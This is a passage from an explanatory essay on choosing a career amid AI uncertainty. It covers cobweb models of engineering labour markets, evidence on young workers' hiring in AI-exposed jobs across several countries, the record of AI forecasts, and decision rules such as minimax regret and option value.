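Petroleum engineering provides the opposite test, because the official forecast was poor while the job market was strong. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018) explain in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* that in 2002 the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast a decline in the occupation because companies had already explored most US oil regions. The Bureau repeated this forecast in its career handbook through the 2008 edition. But from about 2002, job openings outnumbered graduates as the engineers of the 1970s oil boom began to retire. Higher oil prices and new drilling methods then added to demand.

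Students followed the jobs, and the number of bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering more than quintupled between 2003 and 2015. The prediction of decline clearly did not keep students away for long, but this doesn't show that they ignored the handbook. The Bureau also told them in the 2002 edition to expect favourable opportunities despite the decline, and some of the growth came after it had changed its forecast.

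The Bureau became optimistic late. Its 2014–15 handbook projected 26 percent growth from 2012 to 2022, but by the Bureau's own count, employment fell from 38,500 to 35,100 between 2012 and 2014. The next edition cut projected growth to 10 percent. By then, students who had enrolled during the boom were graduating in record numbers into a shrinking occupation.

### The cobweb

Economists describe this pattern with the cobweb model, named for the shape the cycle traces on a graph of supply and demand. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) applied it to American engineers, using data from 1948 to 1972.

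The National Academies' *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* illustrates the cycle with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but new ones take four years to train, so salaries rise and employers complain of a shortage. The high salaries attract students, who graduate together four years later. Salaries then fall and people talk of a glut. Enrolment drops, and four years later employers are short of engineers again.

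To illustrate the cycle, suppose 10,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $80,000. Every extra 1,000 graduates lower the starting salary by $3,200. Every extra $800 in salary attracts 200 more students, so a 1 percent rise in pay increases enrolment by 2 percent. *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, a later review by Freeman, gives a range of 2 to 3 percent for particular professions. Now suppose a new space programme raises the starting salary to $88,000, and students expect the current salary to last.

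| Year | Graduates | Starting salary | New students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $88,000 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | $81,600 | 10,400 |
| 8 | 10,400 | $86,720 | 11,680 |
| 12 | 11,680 | $82,624 | 10,656 |

Students who enrol in year 0 expect to start on $88,000 but get $81,600. Those who enrol in year 4, when engineering looks disappointing, start on about $5,000 more than they expected. The swings shrink each time, and the market settles at about 11,100 graduates and $84,400.

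Students in this example never learn from the previous cycle. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agree that enrolment responds strongly to career prospects, but argue that students look ahead, which makes booms and gluts milder. In their model, a student expects lower pay if many others are already studying engineering, and so is less likely to enrol. They reached this conclusion after trying several assumptions about what students expect, including the cobweb's assumption that they look only at current wages, according to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*. In the example above, students with perfect foresight would go straight to 11,100.

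Both models fit the history of American engineering fairly well. Syverson extended Freeman's model to 1986 in a thesis and found that it tracked engineering enrolment accurately. But the simplest cobweb model is incomplete. If a 1 percent rise in pay increased enrolment by 3 percent instead of 2, the swings in the example would grow every time, which doesn't happen for long in any real profession. Immigration also shortens the cycle, because employers can recruit engineers from abroad in about a year.

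Students who look ahead can also misjudge the job market, because they can find out how many others are studying engineering but not when demand for engineers will change direction. The National Academies similarly says that forecasters find changes of direction much harder to predict than long-term trends. A student who enrolled in petroleum engineering in 2011 would have had to foresee a fall in the price of oil.

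Computing has closely followed the first half of the cobweb model, from high pay to a glut of graduates and then falling enrolment. If it follows the second half, employers will be short of young programmers in about 2030. But that depends on demand holding up, and the model can't be used to predict whether AI will permanently reduce the need for beginners.

### How advice can defeat itself

Career advice that would be good for one person can be bad for everyone when many people follow it. In the engineering example, one extra graduate lowers the starting salary by about $3, so an adviser in year 0 could safely recommend engineering to a single student. If the adviser tells the whole country and 2,000 more students enrol, the starting salary falls by $6,400. Each of them might still be better off than in another occupation, but they would earn less than the advice promised, partly because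 so many people followed it.

Warnings have the opposite effect. In the original market, 10,000 graduates start on $80,000. If a false warning about automation scares off 2,000 of them, starting pay for the rest rises to $86,400. If the warning is correct, automation might reduce demand so much that 10,000 graduates would start on only $72,000. But if 2,500 people heed the warning, the starting salary returns to $80,000. Those who ignored the warning have lost nothing, so it looks like a false alarm, even though pay would have fallen if nobody had listened.

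Students who avoid an occupation because of a forecast can raise pay there only if the number of entrants falls. Training posts in radiology are capped, so someone else takes the place of each student who leaves, and pay stays the same. Even where the number of entrants does fall, pay takes time to change, because people already working in the occupation outnumber one year's graduates many times over.

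Forecasters have often ignored these responses. Starting in 1985, a policy analyst at the National Science Foundation (NSF) produced studies that underlay a prediction that the United States would be short 675,000 scientists and engineers within two decades. A congressional committee later investigated whether politics had influenced the prediction, as Mervis reports in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*. The National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) attributes the error to unexpected events and to models that left out rising wages, immigration and movement between fields, all of which help close a shortage.

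The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations* advised the NSF to stop producing or sponsoring official forecasts of this kind. It listed students choosing careers among the main users of such forecasts and raised the possibility that an official one might do more harm than good. A single official forecast is riskier than several competing ones because it is more likely to lead everyone to make the same career choice at once.

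### Who acts on a warning?

In the German experiment, the figure increased willingness to train only among people without the qualification for university entrance. This may be because less educated people tend to work in more automatable occupations, so they generally saw more alarming figures. The figure had no clear effect on people over 60, who have little time left to benefit from training.

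They may also find it harder to act. Almost half of the German workers said money or a lack of support from their employer kept them from training, and over a third cited a lack of time. Lergetporer and colleagues cite a German study in which 27 percent of workers with the most routine jobs took part in training, compared with 41 percent of those with less routine jobs. A warning that raises everyone's intention to train equally could therefore widen the gap in training between these groups.

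In a Gallup survey of American students, 21 percent of men and 12 percent of women said they had changed their field because of AI. Students on vocational courses were about as likely to say so as those studying technology. In the robot study, most of the extra students went to community colleges, which are cheaper and closer to home than most universities. This suggests that people of modest means respond when the local job market changes, but we can learn little from it about who listens to national forecasts. There is hardly any evidence on how family income or access to a good career adviser affects the response.

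Even less is known about whether the people who changed their plans were better off for it. Most of the students who left computing have not graduated, and nobody has yet followed them into their new careers. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan an experiment that could help. They will tell some undergraduates at a large American state university how generative AI has changed various occupations, give others unrelated information, and then track both groups' courses, degrees and jobs. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, may also link their participants to application and enrolment records. A first-year student who takes part in 2026 would usually graduate in 2030, so evidence on careers will arrive too late for anyone choosing a degree now.

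## What are people being told now, and does the past record count against it?

People choosing a career now can't wait for those experiments, and they are getting plenty of confident advice. Some of the most quoted comes from Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia; Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera; Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; and Hinton.

| Speaker | Occasion | Advice |
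|---|---|---|
| Huang | Speech in Dubai, February 2024 | Children need not learn to code, because the industry's job is to ensure that "nobody has to program" |
| Ng | His newsletter, March 2025 | Telling people not to learn programming will look like "some of the worst career advice ever given" |
| Altman | Stratechery interview, March 2025 | "Get really good at using AI tools" |
| Hinton | Diary of a CEO podcast, June 2025 | "A good bet would be to be a plumber" |
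| Huang | Channel 4 News interview, autumn 2025 | Data centres will need "hundreds of thousands" of electricians, plumbers and carpenters |

Three of the four have products that their advice would help sell. Huang's chips power the AI that writes code and fill the data centres that electricians build. Ng's companies teach programming, and Altman's sells AI tools. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has nothing to gain from recommending plumbing, but his advice about radiology was wrong. A commercial interest doesn't make advice wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence.

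Huang and Ng disagree less than the headlines suggest, since both expect people to direct computers in ordinary language. Huang concluded that students should learn a field such as biology or farming and leave the coding to computers. Ng thinks people who understand code will give computers better instructions, just as a colleague who knew art history got better pictures from an image generator than Ng did.

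### Are young workers losing out in exposed jobs?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, for firms that were clients throughout January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

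Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

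Employers adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

Researchers disagree about how much of the 19 percent AI caused. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, which is about 18 percentage points either way.

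Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Workers in exposed jobs tend to be graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it falls to 8 points, which chance alone could explain. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because if AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, it would hurt graduates most. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

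Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work for the decline in junior jobs. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that they analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and once Lambert and Schindler separated the two factors, the AI effect largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Nobody has reconciled the two results. If remote work is to blame, a student might be able to keep the same choice of occupation and join an employer whose staff come into the office.

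The payroll data overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, and they show a larger gap than national surveys do. Exposed and unexposed occupations were also diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

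### Evidence from other countries

France shows a similar pattern, which suggests that American interest rates and American technology firms are not the whole explanation. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examined more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap is smaller among older workers.

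French hiring in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 22 percent lower relative to the least exposed ones. This isn't directly comparable to the American figure of 19 percent, which measures how many young people are employed rather than how many are hired. A fall in hiring takes time to reduce employment, and Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer French workers are leaving permanent jobs too. Total employment is about the same at firms that use AI intensively as at other firms.

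Swedish data help rule out some other explanations. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study of the entire Swedish workforce up to June 2025, which compared occupations within the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 6.5 percent in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. A weak economy or a struggling employer would tend to reduce hiring in both kinds of job, so the comparison removes much of their effect. Magnus Lodefalk, an economist who worked on the study, thinks generative AI is partly responsible but attributes the general fall in job advertisements mainly to the economy.

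Canada is the main exception. The Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment grew at similar rates between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. Employment rose by about 5 percent among workers under 30 and 10 percent among those aged 30 to 49, and exposure made no clear difference in either group. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from a newer Statistics Canada study.

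But the Canadian test could easily miss an effect like the American one. Mehdi and Frenette counted everyone from 15 to 29 as young, which mixes graduates starting office careers with teenagers working in shops. They also split occupations at the middle of the exposure scale instead of separating the extremes. In Bank of Canada research described by The Logic, the estimated gap in job-finding rates between workers with the highest and lowest exposure grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015 to 2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate.

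Canadian employers have cut back on hiring beginners for other reasons too. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the youth labour market, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to layoffs. When few people leave their jobs and few employers hire, beginners struggle to find work even in occupations that AI can't affect.

Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in exposed occupations, but nobody has measured the reduction well. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a report from the French treasury (DG Trésor), says it is too early to determine the effect on total employment.

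### Learning to code and learning to use AI

This evidence supports neither Huang nor Ng fully. Mehdi and Frenette found that jobs involving a lot of coding grew about as fast as other jobs in Canada, but workers aged 30 to 49 got most of the gains, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. Computing graduates in the United States still earn far more than most of their peers, although fewer find the jobs they trained for. Learning some programming is a small commitment and may help in other fields. Spending four years on it in the hope of a junior developer's job is much riskier than it was in 2012.

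Altman's advice is harder to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do, which show whether they are handing over a task or getting help with it. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks. In occupations where people mostly get help, employment held steady or rose, especially among experienced workers. But employers largely decide how they use AI, so a call-centre worker who becomes excellent with chatbots can't stop the company from using one to answer the phone.

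The advice addresses a real shortage of ideas for using AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France and found that 67 percent of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Only 31 percent of the firms using it had seen productivity gains, and 38 percent of firms said the main obstacle to using AI more was a lack of uses for it. An employee who can find good uses should be valuable to such firms.

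That advantage may not last. Altman compared learning AI tools to learning to code when he left school, and coding paid best for those who learned it before everyone else. The tools also keep getting easier to use, so techniques learned this year may soon be worthless. Still, a person can learn the tools in weeks while working or studying, so trying them carries little risk. Paying thousands of dollars for a degree or certificate is riskier because the skill changes every few months.

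### How safe are the trades?

Skilled trades pay well for jobs that don't require a degree. In May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median electrician earned $62,350 and the median plumber, pipefitter or steamfitter $62,970, compared with $49,500 for all workers. The median for full-time workers with a bachelor's degree was about $80,000 that year, so a trade is an attractive alternative to a degree that doesn't lead to a graduate job, but a less obvious alternative to one that does.

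Most people learn these trades through a four- or five-year apprenticeship with rising pay. An apprentice who qualifies at 23 will have earned wages for several years and have little or no student debt. However, fewer than half of American apprentices finish, so a comparison with university should account for the chance of dropping out of either.

The Bureau projected that employment would grow by 9 percent for electricians between 2024 and 2034, with about 81,000 openings a year, and by 4 percent for plumbers, with about 44,000. Mehdi and Frenette's Canadian figures do not support the assumption that trades have done better than university so far. Over three years, employment in the least exposed jobs grew by 10 percent among people with a trades certificate, while employment among people with at least a bachelor's degree grew by 10 to 20 percent, even in exposed jobs.

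Data centres account for some of the current demand for electricians. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to them is 319,000 jobs above its previous trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If a quarter of those jobs are for electricians, that would be about 80,000, a tenth of the 819,000 electricians in the United States in 2024. If the building stopped and those jobs all disappeared at once, most electricians would still have work. But the number who lost their jobs would roughly equal the number of openings in a normal year, so newly qualified electricians would have to compete with experienced ones for almost every vacancy.

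The number of construction jobs depends on how many data centres companies are building, not on how many they have already built. If the industry adds the same number every year, it needs no more builders, and if it adds half as many, it needs about half the workforce. Maintenance will keep some people employed, but a finished data centre needs far fewer electricians than a building site. An apprentice who starts in 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, and technology companies' spending plans don't reliably extend that far.

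A building slump can hurt workers as much as automation. US construction employment fell by about 30 percent between 2006 and early 2011, after the housing boom ended. Many of those jobs eventually came back, unlike jobs in an occupation that machines have taken over, but an apprentice laid off in 2009 still had to get by in the meantime.

Hinton's case for plumbing depends on his forecast that machines will take a long time to match people at physical work. Robots made progress in 2025, when humanoids made by the company Figure loaded metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Another company, 1X, began taking orders that year for a $20,000 household robot, which would need remote human operators for chores it hadn't learned. But a factory robot can repeat one movement at a workstation designed for it, while a plumber has to reach behind a different sink every day, in buildings whose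 pipes may not match any plan, and a mistake can flood the flat below.

The long delay in introducing driverless trucks supports Hinton's view that physical work is hard to automate. But people have been badly wrong about which skills are safest. Frey and Osborne gave plumbers an automation score of 0.35, about nine times the score for writers. Mehdi and Frenette warn that jobs with little exposure to AI, including the trades, may face a relatively high risk from other kinds of automation.

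AI could affect tradespeople even without robots. An AI model that uses a phone's camera and explains each step could let a beginner do repairs that used to take years of experience. That would help new plumbers and customers but could lower the pay of experienced plumbers. Office workers displaced by AI might also retrain as electricians, which could lower electricians' pay even if no electrical work is automated. These are possibilities, not measured trends, but they matter to a plumber who starts work in 2031 and will need customers until the 2070s.

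### The argument from false alarms

Ng's newsletter includes a reason to ignore people who say programming is finished. Around 1960, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that programming was more likely to become extinct than all-powerful, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Simon won both a Nobel prize and the highest award in computer science, and the number of programmers went on growing for decades. People make the same argument about automation generally. Set out in full, it has four premises:

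1. Most past warnings that machines would soon shrink an occupation were false alarms.
2. What made those warnings false is still true today.
3. If it is still true, most of today's warnings are false alarms too.
4. A person choosing a career should give little weight to a warning that is probably a false alarm.

The claim about past warnings is roughly right, at least for steep declines, which were no more common among the occupations Handel checked than among others. But the number of false alarms depends on when they are counted. Warnings about translators looked like false alarms in 2018 and more like early warnings by 2026. Some of today's other false alarms may also prove to have been early, while warnings that have already come true will still count as correct.

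A forecast that comes true late can still matter a great deal to someone with a long career ahead. Suppose a 22-year-old hears that their occupation will collapse in ten years, and it collapses in twenty. They lose the job at 42, with 25 years left before retirement. A 50-year-old who heard the same forecast would have retired before the collapse and could fairly call the forecast false.

The argument depends on whether the old obstacles remain. One of them is slow adoption, and the evidence for it is still good. In Canada, 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and about 6 percent of those, or fewer than one in a hundred of all businesses, had cut staff because of it. A larger share of French firms use AI, though most have seen little benefit so far. Genre and Parpais report that they expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately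 negative effect on employment.

However, two-thirds of those French firms had started using generative AI within about three and a half years of ChatGPT's release. Unlike factories switching from steam to electricity, companies don't have to install new machinery or rebuild their premises. They still need time to work out how to reorganise the work, and that alone may delay job losses by years, but it protects workers less than when firms also had to wait for equipment.

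The other obstacle is that most jobs involve many tasks. Older AI systems usually did one task each, and Gans points out that each new radiology model needed a huge number of labelled images, which often didn't exist. Automating a job with ten core tasks meant completing ten separate projects. If each had an even chance of succeeding within a decade, independently of the others, the chance of all ten succeeding would have been about 0.1 percent.

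A current model can write, translate, program and read an image, and improvements in one area often come with improvements in the others. The ten projects therefore become closer to one. If that one project has an even chance of succeeding, the chance that machines can do the whole job could be nearer 50 percent than 0.1 percent. Few jobs are at either extreme, because most include some work that is physical, depends on trust or requires someone to take legal responsibility. But the argument that machines do only parts of jobs is much weaker now that one model can do several of those parts.

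Gans treats thriving radiologists as an early sign that jobs are safe from automation, but much of the technology never reached them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for early signs among young workers in jobs exposed to automation, who are not thriving. Gans notes that these workers' troubles may have other causes, such as interest rates or remote work. But nobody can now cite one thriving occupation as proof that other jobs are safe.

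A warning that is probably false may still deserve some attention, just as people keep fire insurance on houses that have never burned down. How much a person should do to avoid a danger depends on its size as well as its probability, and for most occupations in the past both were small.

### How good are forecasts of AI itself?

For most of the field's history, prominent researchers expected too much. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Hinton's forecast for radiology as a whole was too early, and the makers of driverless trucks repeatedly missed their deadlines. If errors always went in this direction, a student could safely add a decade or two to any forecast.

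Since about 2022, forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

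Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had $100 billion in July.

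Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so this conclusion suits him, but the results are easy to check. Eighteen months is a short period, however, and most forecasts that can be scored so soon are about test results and sales. Someone who underestimated how good AI would be at mathematics could still have overestimated its effect on jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The payroll data to June 2026 show nothing on that scale, but the period he gave runs until 2030.

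Forecasters disagree far more about the longer term. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The assumption makes these dates earlier because it excludes the chance that AI reaches that level after 2100 or never.

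People who work at AI companies expect faster progress. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff who answered its survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. These employees see unreleased models, but they also own shares and chose to work there because they thought AI would be important. The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because a machine could make a great discovery in chemistry in 2029 and still be worse than a good lawyer, teacher or sales manager in 2045.

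Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined estimate was that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. When asked a nearly equivalent question, when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they said 2116, which is 69 years later.

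Even the slower forecasts are too soon for an 18-year-old to ignore. A student who starts university in 2027, begins work in 2031 and retires at 67 will work until 2076. If the median expert forecast of 2050 is right, machines will be able to beat top professionals at every kind of office work for more than half of that career. If it happens in 2030, the student won't have graduated yet. The disagreement between forecasts matters much more for the first two decades of the career than for the rest.

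### What carries over from the past

Economists' findings about the steps between a capable machine and a lost job still apply, because they don't depend on how the machine works. Employers will need time to reorganise work, regulators will protect some occupations, and cheaper services will sometimes create enough demand to keep everyone employed. A person who hears that AI can now do most of an accountant's tasks can still reasonably ask who will adopt it, what will happen to the price of accounting and who will sign the accounts.

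Until a few years ago, machines tended to arrive later than forecast, or to do only one thing when they did arrive. That is no longer a sound basis for judging current advice, because recent forecasts have gone wrong in the opposite direction. Historical rates of decline are also a limited guide, because they come from a period when no machine could do a wide range of office work.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will affect an exposed occupation much as earlier computers did, with the usual 15 percent chance of a steep decline over a decade. If AI turns out to be different, the student puts the chance of a steep decline at 60 percent. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 60, or about 29 percent, which is nearly twice the historical rate but well below 50 percent. Almost two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that AI is different, so studying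 more examples of earlier automation would do little to lower the estimate.

The past record is also less reassuring for beginners than for people who already have jobs. Most of the famous alarms proved false because total employment held up. But in the American payroll data, only the youngest workers in exposed occupations fell clearly behind. Total employment in an occupation can therefore hold up for years while the occupation becomes much harder to enter.

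## How can a person choose a career when AI's abilities cannot be forecast?

The student in the last example assumed a 30 percent chance that AI will differ from earlier computers, and calculated a 29 percent chance of a steep decline. Somebody at an AI company might assume 90 percent, and an economist who has studied slow adoption might assume 5 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a steep decline would be 56 percent and 17 percent, respectively. Nobody can show who is right before university applications close, so the student needs a way to choose a career without an agreed forecast.

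### Deciding without agreed probabilities

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls uncertainty deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces affect each other, how likely the outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. A career choice can involve all three. People disagree about whether cheaper work creates more jobs, how fast AI will improve, and whether a dull but secure job is better than an exciting one that may not last.

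Lempert and colleagues, writing for the American research institute RAND, wanted to help governments plan decades ahead. In their method, robust decision making, a computer generates hundreds to millions of possible futures and calculates how each strategy would do in each one. The planners look for futures in which their favourite strategy fails, revise it and test it again. Their goal is a robust strategy, one that does "reasonably well compared to the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios". When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment, no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as new information arrives.

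*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how researchers applied the method to climate policy. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the future. They measured each policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. They also worked out which probabilities would make each policy the best choice, so people who disagreed about the probabilities could see whether their disagreement changed which policy was best.

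### Three careers in three futures

A person choosing a career can do a small version of this by hand. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything the person gets out of a career, including pay and enjoyment, minus the cost of training.

| Option | Slow change | Tasks automated, jobs grow | Broad replacement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long specialist training | 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
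| General degree | 80 | 75 | 40 | 20 |
| Short trade course | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If machines replace most workers, the trade course is the best choice, with a payoff of 50. Specialist training has a payoff of only 20 in that future, 30 less than the trade course, so its regret is 30. In the other two futures, specialist training is the best choice, so its regret is zero. The degree is never the best choice, but its regret is never more than 20. Under the minimax regret rule, a person chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the degree.

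Somebody willing to use probabilities can compare average payoffs instead. Let p be the chance of broad replacement, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected payoffs are then:

specialist training: 90 − 70p

general degree: 77.5 − 37.5p

trade course: 60 − 10p

Specialist training has the highest expected payoff when p is below about 38 percent, the degree does from there to about 64 percent, and the trade course does above that. A student who thinks p is between 10 and 30 percent doesn't need a more precise forecast, because specialist training is the best choice throughout that range. For a student whose range is 30 to 45 percent, a more precise forecast could change the decision.

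However, the answer is sensitive to the payoffs. Suppose the law still requires a licensed specialist to sign off the work, so that specialist training has a payoff of 35 instead of 20 under broad replacement. Its largest regret falls to 15, and it replaces the degree as the minimax regret choice. It also has the highest expected payoff until the probability of broad replacement reaches about 67 percent, above which the trade course has the highest. The degree no longer has the highest expected payoff at any probability. This 15-point change in one payoff affects the choice more than most arguments about AI timelines could, and a student may be able to learn more about that payoff by talking to people in the profession than by reading forecasts.

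### What is wrong with minimising regret?

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret and also set out some of the best objections to it. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) first separates it from the more pessimistic rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, which in the example is the trade course. Suppose somebody watches many tosses of a coin, then must estimate its chance of heads and pay a fine that grows with the error. Guessing one half keeps the expected fine at or below a quarter, so the pessimistic rule recommends that guess even if the coin has landed heads 900 times out of 1,000. Minimising regret avoids this absurd result because the observer compares each guess with the best guess for that coin.

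But minimax regret ignores probabilities. It selects the degree whether the chance of broad replacement is 1 percent or 99 percent. Savage illustrates the drawback with another coin problem, in which the usual estimate is the proportion of heads. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax estimate beats the usual one by at most 0.64 percent, and only if the coin is very close to fair. For most other coins it does worse. Few people would use the minimax estimate unless they already had good reason to think the coin was fair.

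The rule's choice can also depend on options it rejects. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff and compares the rule to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has goose. In the career example, a course in one company's software could be added that pays 125 if change is slow and nothing otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so the rule rejects it. But the degree now falls 45 short of the best option under slow change, while the largest regret for specialist training is still 30, so the rule switches from the degree to specialist training.

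Removing an option can also change the result. If the student can't stand manual work and rules out the trade course, specialist training and the degree tie, each with a largest regret of 20. Expected payoffs don't have this problem, because adding or removing one option doesn't change the averages for the others.

Savage replies that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb" for when people cannot settle on probabilities. On that view, a student should list only options they would seriously consider and treat the result as a reason to examine the degree more closely, not as proof that it is best.

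Mogensen and Thorstad discuss a related objection to robust decision making. A planner who calls a strategy robust because it does well in most of the listed futures may be implicitly treating those futures as equally likely. Specialist training is the best choice in two of the three futures above. If the student splits broad replacement into early, middle and late versions, specialist training may be the best choice in only two of five, even though the student has learned nothing new about AI. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of the method may be able to answer this objection.

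They also ask why anyone should settle for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. They borrow their answer from approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Here, each future counts as a voter that accepts any option with a regret of 20 or less. The degree gets three votes and the others get two each. With a stricter limit of 10, the degree and specialist training tie with two votes each, so the student still has to decide how much regret is acceptable.

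### What is it worth to be able to change course?

The example so far assumes that people choose once and never change their minds. Real students can leave, and the value of being able to leave is called option value.

Suppose the first half of a degree costs a student 10 more than it is worth by itself. The second half will bring either a gain of 40 or a loss of 40, with equal chances, and the student finds out which only after enrolling. A student who had to commit to the whole degree would expect to lose 10 and would stay away. A student who can leave halfway gains 40 from the second half half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 20. Subtracting the loss of 10 on the first half makes enrolling worth 10, all of which is option value.

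In *An Empirical Investigation of the Option Value of College Enrollment*, Stange estimated that the average male American high-school graduate would have paid $14,900 in 1992 dollars, roughly $35,000 today, to be able to make decisions about college as he went along. This option accounted for 14 percent of the value of the opportunity to attend college, and 32 percent for those who were close to undecided about enrolling. About 60 percent of the option's value came from what students learned in their first year.

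Many students use the option to leave college before finishing. Only 51 percent of the 1982 high-school seniors who intended to get a bachelor's degree had one ten years later. Some of those who left may have been right both to enrol and to leave. *The Option Value of Human Capital* points out that graduates can also limit their losses by taking a job that doesn't need a degree.

Stange's estimate depends mostly on what students learn about their own ability and tastes, so it doesn't show how much they would gain by waiting for news about AI. In the career example, though, being able to switch later can make specialist training a better choice. Suppose somebody in specialist training sees broad replacement coming and moves to the trade, losing 10 in the move. Specialist training is then worth 40 in that future instead of 20. It does at least as well as the degree in every future, and its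 largest regret falls from 30 to 10. With only an even chance of seeing the change in time, specialist training is still the best choice on average until broad replacement is about 56 percent likely, compared with 38 percent if switching is impossible.

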